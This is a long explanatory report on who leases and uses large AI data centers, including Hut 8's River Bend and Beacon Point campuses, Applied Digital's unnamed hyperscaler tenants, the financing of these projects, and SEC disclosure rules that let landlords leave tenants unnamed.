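# Who uses the largest AI data centers: unnamed tenants and the difficulty of tracking frontier computing power

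## Who stands between a data center and the people who use its computers?

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds large numbers of specialized chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Companies use the chips to create AI models and run them for customers. The company using the chips often owns neither the chips nor the building. A landowner, a landlord, a tenant and one or more cloud companies may stand between it and the site, and each often has contracts only with its immediate neighbors in the chain.

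This makes it hard for outsiders to tell who uses a given site. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* explains that the group can analyze a site perfectly and still not know who uses it, because AI companies and the cloud companies they rent from often keep the arrangement secret. Epoch AI lists a chip owner for 86 of the database's 96 sites and a user for 71, and grades each entry as confident, likely or speculative.

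The companies involved in River Bend, a data center campus in Louisiana, have made public most of the links between the site and the user of its computers. Hut 8 (2025), a former bitcoin miner that now develops data centers, announced a 15-year, $7.0 billion lease there with a company called Fluidstack, and Google agreed to guarantee the rent. In a separate release the same day, Hut 8 (2025) said that Fluidstack will operate the computers and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will use them. Hut 8 did not mention Anthropic in the lease announcement, and it did not state in either release who would own the chips.

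### From the land to the chatbot

The chain starts with land and electricity. The landowner and the landlord may be sister companies, as in the lease attached to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. One Applied Digital subsidiary owns the land and leases it to another, which rents the building to CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The parent company guarantees the landlord's obligations.

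The power supplier connects the site to the grid. In *Financing the Data Center Boom*, Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026) call power, rather than capital, the main constraint on building. Most developers ask for enough capacity to cover their peak demand at all times, and getting it can take months or years, according to *Data Centers* (2026), a leasing guide from the law firm Orrick. The utility therefore learns early how big a site will be, but it doesn't need to learn who will use it. According to Bishop and Kuschel's *Data Center Lease Considerations* (2026), the lease may determine whether the landlord or the tenant deals with the utility. If the landlord does, the utility has no contract with the tenant or the tenant's customers.

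The landlord develops or owns the data center and supplies the space, the power and usually some of the cooling. Torys' *Watt's the difference* (2026) describes the lease as part real estate agreement and part service contract, with rent that landlords often set per kilowatt of committed power instead of per square foot. CoreWeave's lease from Applied Digital, for example, covers six halls of 25 megawatts each, or 150 megawatts in all. The monthly rent for a hall is the rate per kilowatt multiplied by the hall's power, so it does not depend on what CoreWeave computes there.

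The tenant signs that lease. Foley's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026) lists Meta, CoreWeave, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft together under the heading "Tenants/Hyperscalers". Strictly, a hyperscaler is one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle, though landlords use the word loosely for any very large tenant. The grouping makes sense to a builder looking for somebody to take the space, but it is less helpful to anyone asking who uses the computers, since Meta develops its own AI models while CoreWeave rents chips to others. Knowing that CoreWeave is the tenant mostly leaves open which of its customers use the chips.

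A landlord has every reason to know its tenant's finances, because the rent repays the construction debt. It may know very little about what goes on inside. Bishop and Kuschel, who are real estate lawyers, report that tenants restrict access even for landlords and often do not want the public to know their identity. They describe three ways of dividing the upkeep:

- The landlord maintains everything except the tenant's own property.
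- The landlord looks after the structure, building systems and common areas, and the tenant looks after its own premises.
- The tenant does nearly everything, an arrangement that suits tenants who want the landlord out once the shell is up.

At River Bend, Hut 8 expected to sign a separate agreement with Fluidstack for the day-to-day running of the data center. Hut 8 would then have people on the site, but a technician who tends the cooling system can learn how hard the computers are working without learning who is using them.

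A famous name on a deal can also mislead, because that company may not be the tenant. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) distinguishes financings in which a hyperscaler leases the space itself, as at Hut 8's Beacon Point campus in Texas, from those in which it only guarantees the rent of a tenant with no credit rating, as at River Bend. There, Google pays the rent if the tenant, Fluidstack, fails to.

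The chips in a data center can also have a separate owner. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the hardware and OpenAI as its user, and cautions that a chip owner need not own or operate the facility. Still more companies are involved at another Texas site, in Hale County. Under TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement*, dated September 2025, Aligned owns the land and leases part of it to FS AB LLC, which subleases the data center space to Fluidstack. The agreement also provides for equipment that Google may own inside Fluidstack's space. Other companies, identified only as "certain Colocation Parties", have a site access agreement with Fluidstack or an affiliate (colocation means keeping your own machines in someone else's building). The landlord, FS AB, is not a party to that access agreement.

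A compute provider, such as a hyperscaler or a neocloud, sells the use of chips over a network, and its customer may be another compute provider. In June 2025, unnamed sources told Reuters that CoreWeave would supply computing capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would resell it to OpenAI (*CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI*, The Star, 2025). In such a deal, CoreWeave's paying customer is Google, and whether CoreWeave knows about OpenAI depends on what Google tells it.

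AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic come next, followed by the people who use their chatbots and the businesses that build products on their models. These customers accept terms of service and pay by subscription or by volume of use. They usually don't know which data center processes their requests.

### Renting a building and renting chips

News reports use "lease" for two different purchases. In the first, a landlord supplies a "powered shell", a building with electricity, and the tenant brings its own servers and processors. Clifford Chance describes a 15-year initial term with options to extend as common. Many of these leases are "triple net", which means the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

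In the second, the provider owns or controls the machines and the customer pays to use them. A small customer can rent a few chips by the hour with a credit card, while a large one reserves a whole cluster for years. When the customer gets raw computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them, the industry calls the product infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

The price of a deal often indicates whether the tenant is renting only a building or the computers inside it too. River Bend's $7.0 billion over 15 years is about $29 million per megawatt of computing equipment. In August 2026, Capelouto (2026) reported in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that Anthropic would pay the neocloud Nscale $45 billion to use a single 460-megawatt building in West Virginia, or about $98 million per megawatt, and called the deal a lease. The comparison is rough because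 the two contracts may run for different lengths, but at that price Anthropic is almost certainly paying for computers as well as the building. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment to build, including $26 million for servers and networking.

The two contracts also give the landlord and the compute provider different information. The landlord of a powered shell knows who its single long-term tenant is and how much power that tenant draws. A compute provider knows the account holder, the number of chips and hours used, and perhaps something about the workload. Its customers can change from one day to the next without any change to the building's lease.

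### Megawatts, FLOP and training runs

Companies state the size of a site in megawatts because power limits how many chips can run there. The figure can refer to either IT capacity or utility capacity. IT capacity, also called critical IT load, is the power available to servers, storage and networking. Utility capacity is the power the grid connection can deliver, which also has to cover cooling, lighting and electrical losses. River Bend's first phase has 245 megawatts of IT capacity and 330 megawatts of utility capacity, a ratio of about 1.35. The Tech Capital reports 704 megawatts of IT capacity and 1,000 megawatts of utility capacity at Beacon Point. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

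Companies sometimes confuse utility capacity with IT capacity in their announcements. In its release on the Anthropic partnership, Hut 8 called 245 megawatts "utility capacity" in one sentence, but the list directly below gave 245 as the IT capacity and 330 as the utility capacity. Anyone who compares sites using only headlines can be off by about a third.

Only part of the IT load reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates, from the specifications of a recent Nvidia system, that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, that all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and that the whole facility draws 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. By these estimates, the facility draws 2.44 times the power of its AI chips, so about 41 of every 100 megawatts entering the site run the chips.

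A chip's speed is the number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, it can perform per second. Epoch AI expresses a site's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it, counting each H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. It puts Abilene, with 824 megawatts of IT power, at about 1.02 million H100s, or roughly 2 × 10^21 operations per second. Such figures are often estimates because Epoch AI commonly has to infer the type of chip from the owner and the date.

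A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially updates it. People measure it by total FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds × share of the peak achieved

If a developer used all of Abilene for 30 days and kept the chips at 40 percent of their peak, a figure chosen only for illustration, the run would total about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A site a tenth as large could reach the same total in 300 days. A site's power capacity therefore limits how fast a run can go, but no one can tell from it whether a run took place.

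The other main use is running a finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but requests arrive continuously. The same site can do both, as at River Bend, where Anthropic will train and run its models, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*. Someone can therefore know a site, its size and its user without knowing how much of its time goes to training and how much to inference.

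### Why "end user" has no single meaning

In the simplest sense, the end user is the organization whose work runs on the computers, regardless of who owns or leases the building or the chips. But officials with different jobs trace the chain of owners and tenants to different points.

For a county, the practical answer is the company behind the permit. That may be the only answer, because some developers apply for permits before they have a tenant, according to *Transparency*, an AI Now Institute guide for local governments. The institute uses "end user" for companies much further removed from the data center, such as Palantir, a surveillance-technology company that counts as an end user of an Amazon data center because it buys cloud services from Amazon. By the same reasoning, the US immigration agency that is Palantir's customer could also count as an end user, and it is not obvious where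 to stop.

An export official tries to identify the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, because a subsidiary registered in one country may take orders from a headquarters in another. An AI regulator tries to identify the developer that trains the model, wherever that developer rents its computers.

All of these answers can change during a lease. Kohli and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts around seven years, and perhaps as little as three, so a 15-year lease will probably outlast at least one set of machines. The contracts also allow new companies to move in. Under its lease from Applied Digital, CoreWeave generally needs the landlord's written consent to sublet or assign the lease, and must supply the new company's name and financial statements. It does not need consent to let colocation customers install their own equipment, or for another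 class of transfers whose definition is redacted in the public copy of the lease. A customer who rents CoreWeave's chips over a network occupies no space, so on a natural reading of the lease, CoreWeave need not tell the landlord.

When landlords can approve or reject a new tenant, they mostly check whether it can pay. Clifford Chance advises them to tie consent to a credit rating or a test of net worth. A guarantor can also become the tenant. If Fluidstack stops paying rent at the Hale County site or becomes insolvent, the landlord and Google, the guarantor, have 90 days to agree on a replacement. If they don't agree, Google may take over the sublease. It can pay a fee to exit instead only if six years have passed or the equipment in place could use less than half of the agreed power.

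At River Bend, the company that holds the lease could end up several steps removed from the one using the computers. Suppose that in year eight Anthropic moves its work to newer chips elsewhere. Fluidstack keeps the lease and rents the old machines to a cloud company, which sells time on them to the Singapore subsidiary of a foreign manufacturer. The manufacturer uses them to run a finished model it got from someone else.

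| Who asks | As announced in 2025 | Year eight, in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Local official: who is behind the permit? | Hut 8 | Hut 8 |
| Lender: who owes the rent? | Fluidstack, with Google behind it | Fluidstack, with Google behind it |
| Export official: who controls the customer using the chips? | Anthropic | The manufacturer |
| AI regulator: who trains models there? | Anthropic | Nobody |

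The local official and the lender would notice nothing, because the state's announcement, Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site*, describes Fluidstack as a tenant with Google's backing, and that description would still be accurate in year eight.

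## How often is the tenant left unnamed?

Hut 8 named its tenant at River Bend on the day it announced the lease. It has since announced three more leases for AI data centers without naming the tenant in any of them. Those three make up nearly four-fifths of the utility capacity the company has leased out for AI. It is harder to say whether other landlords withhold names as often, because the evidence is limited to scattered announcements and one database built for a different purpose.

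### The tenant at Beacon Point

The best-documented case of an unnamed tenant is at Beacon Point, the campus Hut 8 is building in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. Hut 8 announced the first lease there on May 6, 2026. It covers 352 megawatts of IT capacity for 15 years and is worth $9.8 billion, or $25.1 billion if the tenant uses all three five-year extensions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), the company declined to name the tenant and called it a "high-investment-grade company".

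A lender can infer from an investment-grade credit rating that a tenant will probably pay its rent, but not what the tenant does. Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, told Reuters that the tenant must pay whether or not it uses the space and cannot cancel just because its plans change (Sriram, 2026, *Hut 8 signs about US$10 billion AI data centre lease in Texas*). Hut 8 also disclosed that the tenant would install computing equipment for large-scale AI training and operations, but in May the public did not know who the tenant was.

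In a summary of the deal, Hut 8 (2026) did name the other companies working on the project: the utility American Electric Power, the equipment supplier Vertiv and the engineering firm Jacobs. It said the site would follow DSX, a standard Nvidia design for large AI data centers. Hut 8's law firm, King & Spalding, called the tenant "confidential" in its own account of the deal.

On July 20 the same tenant leased the rest of the campus. Quartz (2026) reported a second 15-year lease on another 352 megawatts for another $9.8 billion, which brought the total to 704 megawatts and $19.6 billion. The body of Hut 8's regulatory filing, *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), gives the size and length of the lease but does not describe the tenant. Hut 8 attached its press release, but not the lease. Applied Digital, by contrast, made its lease with CoreWeave public, with some passages redacted.

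### Nvidia, Lambda and Anthropic

Eight days later, on July 28, the Financial Times reported that the tenant was Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal, according to Reuters (Rajan and Mukherjee, 2026, *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*). The newspaper added that Nvidia might sublease the site to neoclouds that buy its chips. Hut 8 did not respond to Reuters, and an Nvidia spokesperson spoke about working with "ecosystem partners" but neither confirmed nor denied the report.

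Readers could easily have missed Nvidia when guessing from the published descriptions of Hut 8's tenant. Reuters quoted Hut 8's July description, "existing investment-grade customer". The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre* used the phrase "unnamed, investment-grade hyperscaler" and attributed it to Hut 8's filings. Nvidia sells chips to hyperscalers but is not one itself, at least in the strict sense, so a reader who took that phrase literally would have considered only Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

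The end user was not reported until a month after the tenant was known. On August 31 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would pay the neocloud Lambda $35 billion for computing power from a site in Nueces County, and that Nvidia would hold the lease on the building. A source confirmed the Anthropic deal to Reuters, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). The same source put the capacity at about 350 megawatts, according to BIC Magazine, which cited the Reuters story. A source also told the news agency AFP that the contract runs for six years, according to eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026). Reuters and AFP each relied on one unnamed person, possibly the same one.

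The reports describe this chain:

| Link | What the customer gets | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 to its tenant | The buildings: 704 MW for 15 years, $19.6 billion | Hut 8 announced both leases but not the tenant's name |
| The tenant is Nvidia | | The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal reported it; Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Nvidia to Lambda | Access to the site, at an unknown price | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
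| Lambda to Anthropic | Computing power: about 350 MW for six years, $35 billion | The Wall Street Journal reported it; Reuters and AFP each cited a source |

The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) gives a different account, in which Lambda holds the lease and Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity. The Wall Street Journal's version is more likely to be right, because it agrees with what five people had told the Financial Times a month earlier and because "high-investment-grade" is a natural description of Nvidia but not of a startup like Lambda. The two versions may also conflict less than they seem to, since a company that subleases a building could loosely be said to hold a lease on it.

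The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal* warns against adding together the sums in these reports, because Hut 8's figure is rent for buildings and Anthropic's is the price of computing. The rent works out at about $1.9 million per megawatt per year, and Anthropic's payment to Lambda at almost $17 million, nine times as much. The Lambda figure is close to the roughly $16 million Anthropic will pay Nscale in West Virginia, under a contract that also runs for six years, according to AFP. Nobody outside the Lambda deal knows how much of Anthropic's payment Lambda passes on to Nvidia.

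It is unclear who will use the other half of the campus. Anthropic's 350 megawatts almost exactly match one of the two 352-megawatt phases, but The Energy Mag notes that the reports do not establish whether Anthropic will stay within that phase. If it does, Nvidia has leased the other 352-megawatt phase for a user nobody has publicly identified.

The second question is what happens when Anthropic's contract ends. Nvidia's reported leases run nine years longer, and the rent rises by 3 percent a year. If the two contracts start together, about $3.4 billion of the $9.8 billion rent for one phase falls due during Anthropic's six years and $6.4 billion after that. The companies have not disclosed who bears the risk of having to find another customer. Hut 8 expects to finish the first building in late 2027, so the end user could change around the end of 2033 without any change to the lease.

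### A lease without a name or an address

On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with "a Developer of Frontier AI Models", meaning a company that trains the most capable models. Besides leaving the tenant unnamed, Hut 8 did not identify the location, the utility or the equipment supplier, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). In the earlier Beacon Point deal, the campus was publicly known.

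In some ways the December description is more informative than the one in May. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a handful of other companies train frontier models. The tenant is also probably the end user, since an AI developer that leases a whole building most likely wants it for its own models. But some developers also sell computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), for example, cites Anthropic's stock market prospectus in reporting that Google is one of the company's main suppliers.

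The site already has about 200 megawatts of utility capacity connected to the grid, and Hut 8 aims to finish construction in the second quarter of 2027. The tenant seems to be paying extra for that speed. Its rent is $2.0 million a year per megawatt of utility capacity, compared with $1.3 million at Beacon Point. The longer lease and its yearly increases explain only a small part of the difference. The rent may also cover more work, because Hut 8 is designing and building the data center itself for the first time.

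Investors could not fully reconcile the new lease with Hut 8's earlier figures. The company put its contracted AI leases at $35.4 billion after the deal, but EconoTimes pointed out that the previous total of $26.6 billion plus the new lease's $7.2 billion makes only $33.8 billion. A fourth, unannounced site is unlikely to explain the remaining $1.6 billion, because the capacity figures do add up, rising from 1,330 to 1,530 megawatts.

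### Applied Digital's unnamed hyperscalers

Applied Digital also left its tenant unnamed when it announced a 15-year, $7.5 billion lease in April 2026. The lease covers 300 megawatts of IT capacity at Delta Forge 1, a new campus of more than 500 acres. According to Lamba, who covered the deal for Reuters, the company described the tenant only as a US-based hyperscaler and the location as the southern United States. If the company used "hyperscaler" in its strict sense, there are few candidates. Lamba listed Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. But the Beacon Point case is a reason not to assume that landlords and reporters always use the word that way.

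The announcement also pointed to another tenant. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said the company now had "two U.S. based investment-grade hyperscalers", but he named neither in the statement Quartz quoted. The company counted three hyperscale tenants in all, and the third is presumably CoreWeave. It had more than $23 billion in contracted revenue, over half of it from investment-grade customers. If the two hyperscalers are the only such customers, the earlier one must be committed to at least $4 billion.

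### Unnamed tenants and unnamed end users

Either the tenant or the tenant's customer can be public while the other is secret. Different companies control the two pieces of information, so learning one may not help identify the other.

Both Fluidstack, the tenant, and Anthropic are publicly named at River Bend. Cooley, Fluidstack's law firm, also publicized the lease in *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025). CoreWeave's lease from Applied Digital is public too, but it does not identify CoreWeave's customers. Similarly, if Hut 8 had named Nvidia in May, the public would have known who owed the rent at Beacon Point, but Lambda and Anthropic would still have been hidden.

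Google's guarantee at River Bend is part of a much larger total. The Next Web reports that Google has guaranteed $44 billion in lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. Google may also supply chips to those sites or rent some of their capacity, but a guarantee alone isn't evidence that it does either.

Sometimes a tenant is named before a site has been found. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, has announced a partnership in which Anthropic will be the main tenant of data centers, but the partners have yet to find sites. Funds managed by Macquarie will own the venture together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. In the December lease, by contrast, Hut 8 has a site and a tenant but has disclosed neither. A county official who hears that Anthropic is looking for land still cannot tell whether a particular developer is working for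 Anthropic.

### How much capacity has no named tenant?

The table lists the four leases with unnamed tenants and includes River Bend for comparison. The last column gives the description each landlord used when it announced the deal.

| Announced | Landlord and site | Size | Term | Base value | Tenant, as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW IT | 15 years | $7.0 billion | Fluidstack |
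| April 2026 | Applied Digital, Delta Forge 1, southern US | 300 MW IT | 15 years | $7.5 billion | US-based, investment-grade hyperscaler |
| May 2026 | Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas (first phase) | 352 MW IT | 15 years | $9.8 billion | "high-investment-grade" tenant |
| July 2026 | Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas (second phase) | 352 MW IT | 15 years | $9.8 billion | "existing investment-grade customer" |
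| December 2026 | Hut 8, undisclosed site | about 200 MW utility | 18 years | $7.2 billion | "Developer of Frontier AI Models" |

The April, May and July leases add up to 1,004 megawatts of IT capacity. The December figure of 200 megawatts is utility capacity, which supports about 143 megawatts of computing equipment at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4. Together, the leases total about 1,150 megawatts of IT capacity and $34.3 billion in rent. If the tenants filled the buildings as densely as the Abilene site, they would have the equivalent of about 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips. None of this capacity is running yet, and the landlords expect the first building to open in 2027.

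This sum covers only two landlords, not the whole market. Both are publicly traded and eager to tell investors about new contracts. A private developer can sign a lease without announcing it, so its tenant would not be counted even as unnamed. The list may be incomplete even for these two landlords, since it omits Applied Digital's earlier hyperscaler.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as unnamed. If we accept the newspaper reports about Nvidia, both Beacon Point leases drop out, leaving about 440 megawatts. If we count by end user instead, about half of Beacon Point might go back in, because only about 350 of its 704 megawatts have a reported user.

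Epoch AI's database gives a rough count across many more landlords. It lists no user for 25 of its 96 sites, or about one in four. But Epoch AI records what researchers can find out, not just what companies announce, so it may have used leaks or permits to identify some users that the companies did not name. The share of sites announced without a named user could therefore be well above a quarter. The database is also limited to large sites, which attract the most attention from reporters and analysts.

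The $34.3 billion is small beside the market. By June 30, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic alone had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Anthropic leases chips as well as buildings. Forlini puts the company's total commitments for computing and infrastructure at between $542 billion and $567 billion, though Global Data Center Hub cautions that the measures in Anthropic's prospectus overlap and cannot simply be added. Investors can learn from such totals how much Anthropic owes, but not whether any of it is for a particular building in Texas.

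## Why do tenants want secrecy, and why do landlords and lenders accept it?

Bishop and Kuschel's account suggests that it is usually the tenant who wants secrecy, since a landlord would often gain from naming a famous customer. Most of the five common explanations for this secrecy become weaker once the tenant has signed.

### The tenant's reasons

The best-documented reason for secrecy is financial. Early in a large project, developers commonly sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments, which stop officials from revealing certain information. The Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) reports that negotiating under an NDA, or through a shell company that hides the buyer, can secure better deals on land and subsidies. A landowner who learns that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies will probably ask for more. The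 argument is weaker for electricity, since many utilities charge regulated rates that do not depend on who the customer is.

The saving is hard to measure because nobody sees what the same farmer would have asked a named buyer to pay. Part of it comes at the expense of landowners and taxpayers. The saving also can't explain much of the secrecy that continues once the land and power are in place. Hut 8 withheld the tenant's name even after leasing out all of Beacon Point, and did so again in December for a site already connected to the grid.

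Secrecy also lets developers play one location off against another, according to the Uptime Institute. Officials in two counties may not realize they are bidding for the same project. The advantage ends at each site when the deal closes, but a company that keeps building will be negotiating elsewhere. Anthropic gave up some of this advantage when it let Macquarie name it as the main tenant of data centers that did not yet have sites.

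Tenants may want secrecy even after signing a lease, to hide their expansion plans from competitors. Developers describe NDAs as protection for sensitive commercial information. A rival who knew the tenant, size and opening date of every site could estimate when an AI developer would be able to train a larger model. That information is most useful before the building opens and much less useful a year or two later. Still, Anthropic allowed Hut 8 to name it as the tenant at River Bend four months before Hut 8 raised the money to build there, so at least one frontier developer can do without this protection.

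If Nvidia is the Beacon Point tenant, it may have had its own reason for secrecy. Its big customers include hyperscalers that rent out chips, and they might not like to see Nvidia reserving buildings for competing neoclouds.

Companies also commonly cite security, the one reason that becomes stronger once a building is running, when it holds billions of dollars of equipment and perhaps the files that make up a trained model. Withholding the tenant's name makes it harder to work out which building holds a particular developer's models, or which contractors to attack to reach them. It does little to hide the building itself, since a campus of several hundred acres is visible from the road. But OpenAI's use of Abilene and Anthropic's plans for River Bend are public, so those companies evidently thought the risk manageable. They can still keep floor plans, suppliers and access procedures secret.

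The last reason, avoiding opposition, usually comes from critics. The Uptime Institute reports that environmental and community groups accuse developers of using NDAs to escape public scrutiny of energy use, water and tax breaks. If that is the aim, the need for secrecy mostly ends once the developer has the final permit. The institute also describes operators rethinking NDAs because the secrecy itself has angered residents.

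Competition and security are the most plausible remaining reasons for secrecy in a lease like Hut 8's in December, on a site with working power. The tenant may also simply have a policy of never being named, which has no drawback for it if the landlord agrees.

### How a landlord borrows without publishing the name

Most landlords would give up some publicity for a financially strong tenant, because such a tenant makes a building much cheaper to finance. Before CoreWeave went public in 2025, executives quoted in Bisnow's *$5B Data Center Development Deal With CoreWeave Shows Investors' Faith* said that financing a building leased to a young AI company cost over 3 percentage points more per year than financing one leased to a hyperscaler, though CoreWeave's premium could be as low as 1.75 points. On a loan of $4.25 billion, 3 points is about $128 million a year.

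Some investors refused such deals. Dave Ferdman, president of Primary Digital Infrastructure, said several of his sources of capital rejected any tenant that was neither a hyperscaler nor CoreWeave. "It's too much mystery," he said, referring to whether these companies could pay for 15 years. At Beacon Point, by contrast, the public does not know the tenant's name, but the lenders almost certainly do.

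Lenders learn the tenant's name from the lease. Messina, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperscaler Data Centers*, write that lenders typically expect a copy of the lease before they provide money, along with the construction contract and outside reports on the project. Credit rating agencies also need the name, because they can't assess a tenant's credit without knowing who it is. Clifford Chance reports that every agency treats the tenant's credit quality as the most important single input to its rating.

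Hut 8 raised the money for the first phase of Beacon Point in June 2026. Its subsidiary Beacon Point DC LLC sold $4.25 billion of senior secured notes, which are bonds with a first claim on the project, according to a Hut 8 announcement carried by Stockwatch (2026). The law firm Cahill (2026), which represented the banks that first bought the notes, describes the sale as a Rule 144A offering. That rule lets banks resell bonds to large institutions without registering them for sale to the public, so Hut 8 did not have to publish a prospectus.

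The public learned the credit rating of the notes and a little about the tenant. Converge Digest described the tenant as confidential and rated AA- or higher, near the top of the scale. Hut 8 could tell the buyers of the notes more than it told its own shareholders. Hut 8 (2026) announced the offering under a heading named for Regulation FD, which generally bars companies from giving selected investors important information before everyone else but makes an exception for people who agree to keep it confidential.

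The notes are also non-recourse, so if the project fails, the noteholders can claim its assets but not the rest of Hut 8's. They therefore care much more about the tenant than about Hut 8, and look closely at how the tenant could stop paying. Clifford Chance calls a right to terminate "for convenience", or without a particular reason, a non-starter. It advises landlords to limit termination, if they allow it at all, to serious failures on their own side or very long disruptions that neither party caused. Lenders also want limits on rent reductions for power cuts and poor service. They give little or no credit for extensions that the tenant can decline, so the rent from the first 15 years has to repay the debt.

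The rent at Beacon Point should be enough to repay the debt. With increases of 3 percent a year, total rent of $9.8 billion implies about $530 million in the first year, and the tenant also pays most running costs. Repaying the $4.25 billion of notes in equal installments over 15 years, at their interest rate of 6.129 percent, would take about $440 million a year. Even the first year's rent would exceed that by about a fifth, though the real repayment schedule may be different.

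A weaker tenant can get similar financing if a stronger company guarantees its rent, as Google does for Fluidstack at River Bend. Clifford Chance recommends that the guarantor commit itself when the tenant signs the lease. If the guarantee starts only when rent does, or covers only part of it, the lenders are exposed while the building is going up, and the bonds are likely to get a "high yield", or junk, rating. Chowdhry (2026), in *Hut 8*, gives the terms of the River Bend notes, which can be set beside those for Beacon Point:

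| | River Bend | Beacon Point, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Whose credit supports the rent | Google, as guarantor of Fluidstack | The unnamed tenant |
| Amount borrowed | $3.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Interest rate | 6.192% | 6.129% |
| Rating of the notes | BBB-, from S&P and Fitch | Baa2, from Moody's (equivalent to BBB) |

Both ratings are investment grade but well below the rating of the company backing the rent. BBB is five steps below AA-. The gap reflects risks that even the most reliable tenant can't remove, above all that Hut 8 might not finish the building.

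Hut 8, whose tenant is unnamed, borrowed at the better rate. Clifford Chance puts the difference at about 0.2 percentage points, presumably measured against market interest rates at the time, which would explain why it is larger than the gap in the table. On $4.25 billion, that saves Hut 8 about $8.5 million a year. Clifford Chance says this is consistent with investors preferring a strong tenant to a strong guarantor, but cautions that the timing and the construction protections also differed. At the very least, withholding the tenant's name from the public did not noticeably raise the cost of borrowing.

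### What securities law requires

A listed landlord has duties to its shareholders as well as its lenders. When a US company signs an important contract outside the ordinary course of its business, it must normally report it within four business days under Item 1.01 of Form 8-K. A guide on freewritings.law (2022) explains that the company has to give the date, the parties and the main terms. A subsidiary's contract also counts if it is material to the parent, according to staff answers on the form from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017).

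In May 2025, Applied Digital reported two leases under Item 1.01 and named CoreWeave as the tenant (Applied Digital, 2025). Hut 8 instead reported the second Beacon Point lease under Item 8.01, "Other Events", in its filing of July 20, 2026. That heading is for news a company chooses to report, and it does not require the company to name the parties to a contract.

Hut 8 did not explain the choice in the filing. The most likely argument is that a company in the business of leasing data centers signs leases in the ordinary course of business. Under the federal rule on filing contracts, *17 CFR § 229.601* (2023), a contract is ordinary if it "ordinarily accompanies the kind of business" the company conducts. But even an ordinary contract must be filed if the company's business is "substantially dependent" on it, such as a continuing contract to sell the major part of its products or services.

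That exception could well apply to Beacon Point. Figures from Hut 8 (2026) show that in July this tenant accounted for 704 of the company's 949 megawatts of contracted AI capacity, or 74 percent. It also accounted for 74 percent of the contracted rent, a share that fell to 55 percent after the December lease. Hut 8 could reply that it earns no rent there yet and has other businesses. If the exception applies, Hut 8 would need to file the lease with its quarterly report for the period in which it signed the lease, not with the first announcement.

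Hut 8 used both headings for its December lease filing, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026). The filing also covered changes to a separate colocation agreement, so Hut 8 may have used Item 1.01 only for those changes.

A company that files a contract with the SEC may redact a term if it is not material and the company actually treats it as private. Until 2019, companies generally had to ask the SEC for permission and attach the full contract. Breheny, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Maintaining the Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information*, explain that in most cases companies now decide for themselves and mark the gaps with brackets, though the SEC's staff may ask for the original. The staff can order the company to restore what it removed. The public can later see the letters that open and close such a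 review, but not the arguments in between.

Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, dissented from the change in 2019 and criticized letting companies redact without first requesting confidential treatment, according to Gibson Dunn. In 2021 the SEC also dropped the requirement that publication would cause competitive harm, so a landlord no longer has to show that naming its tenant would cause such harm.

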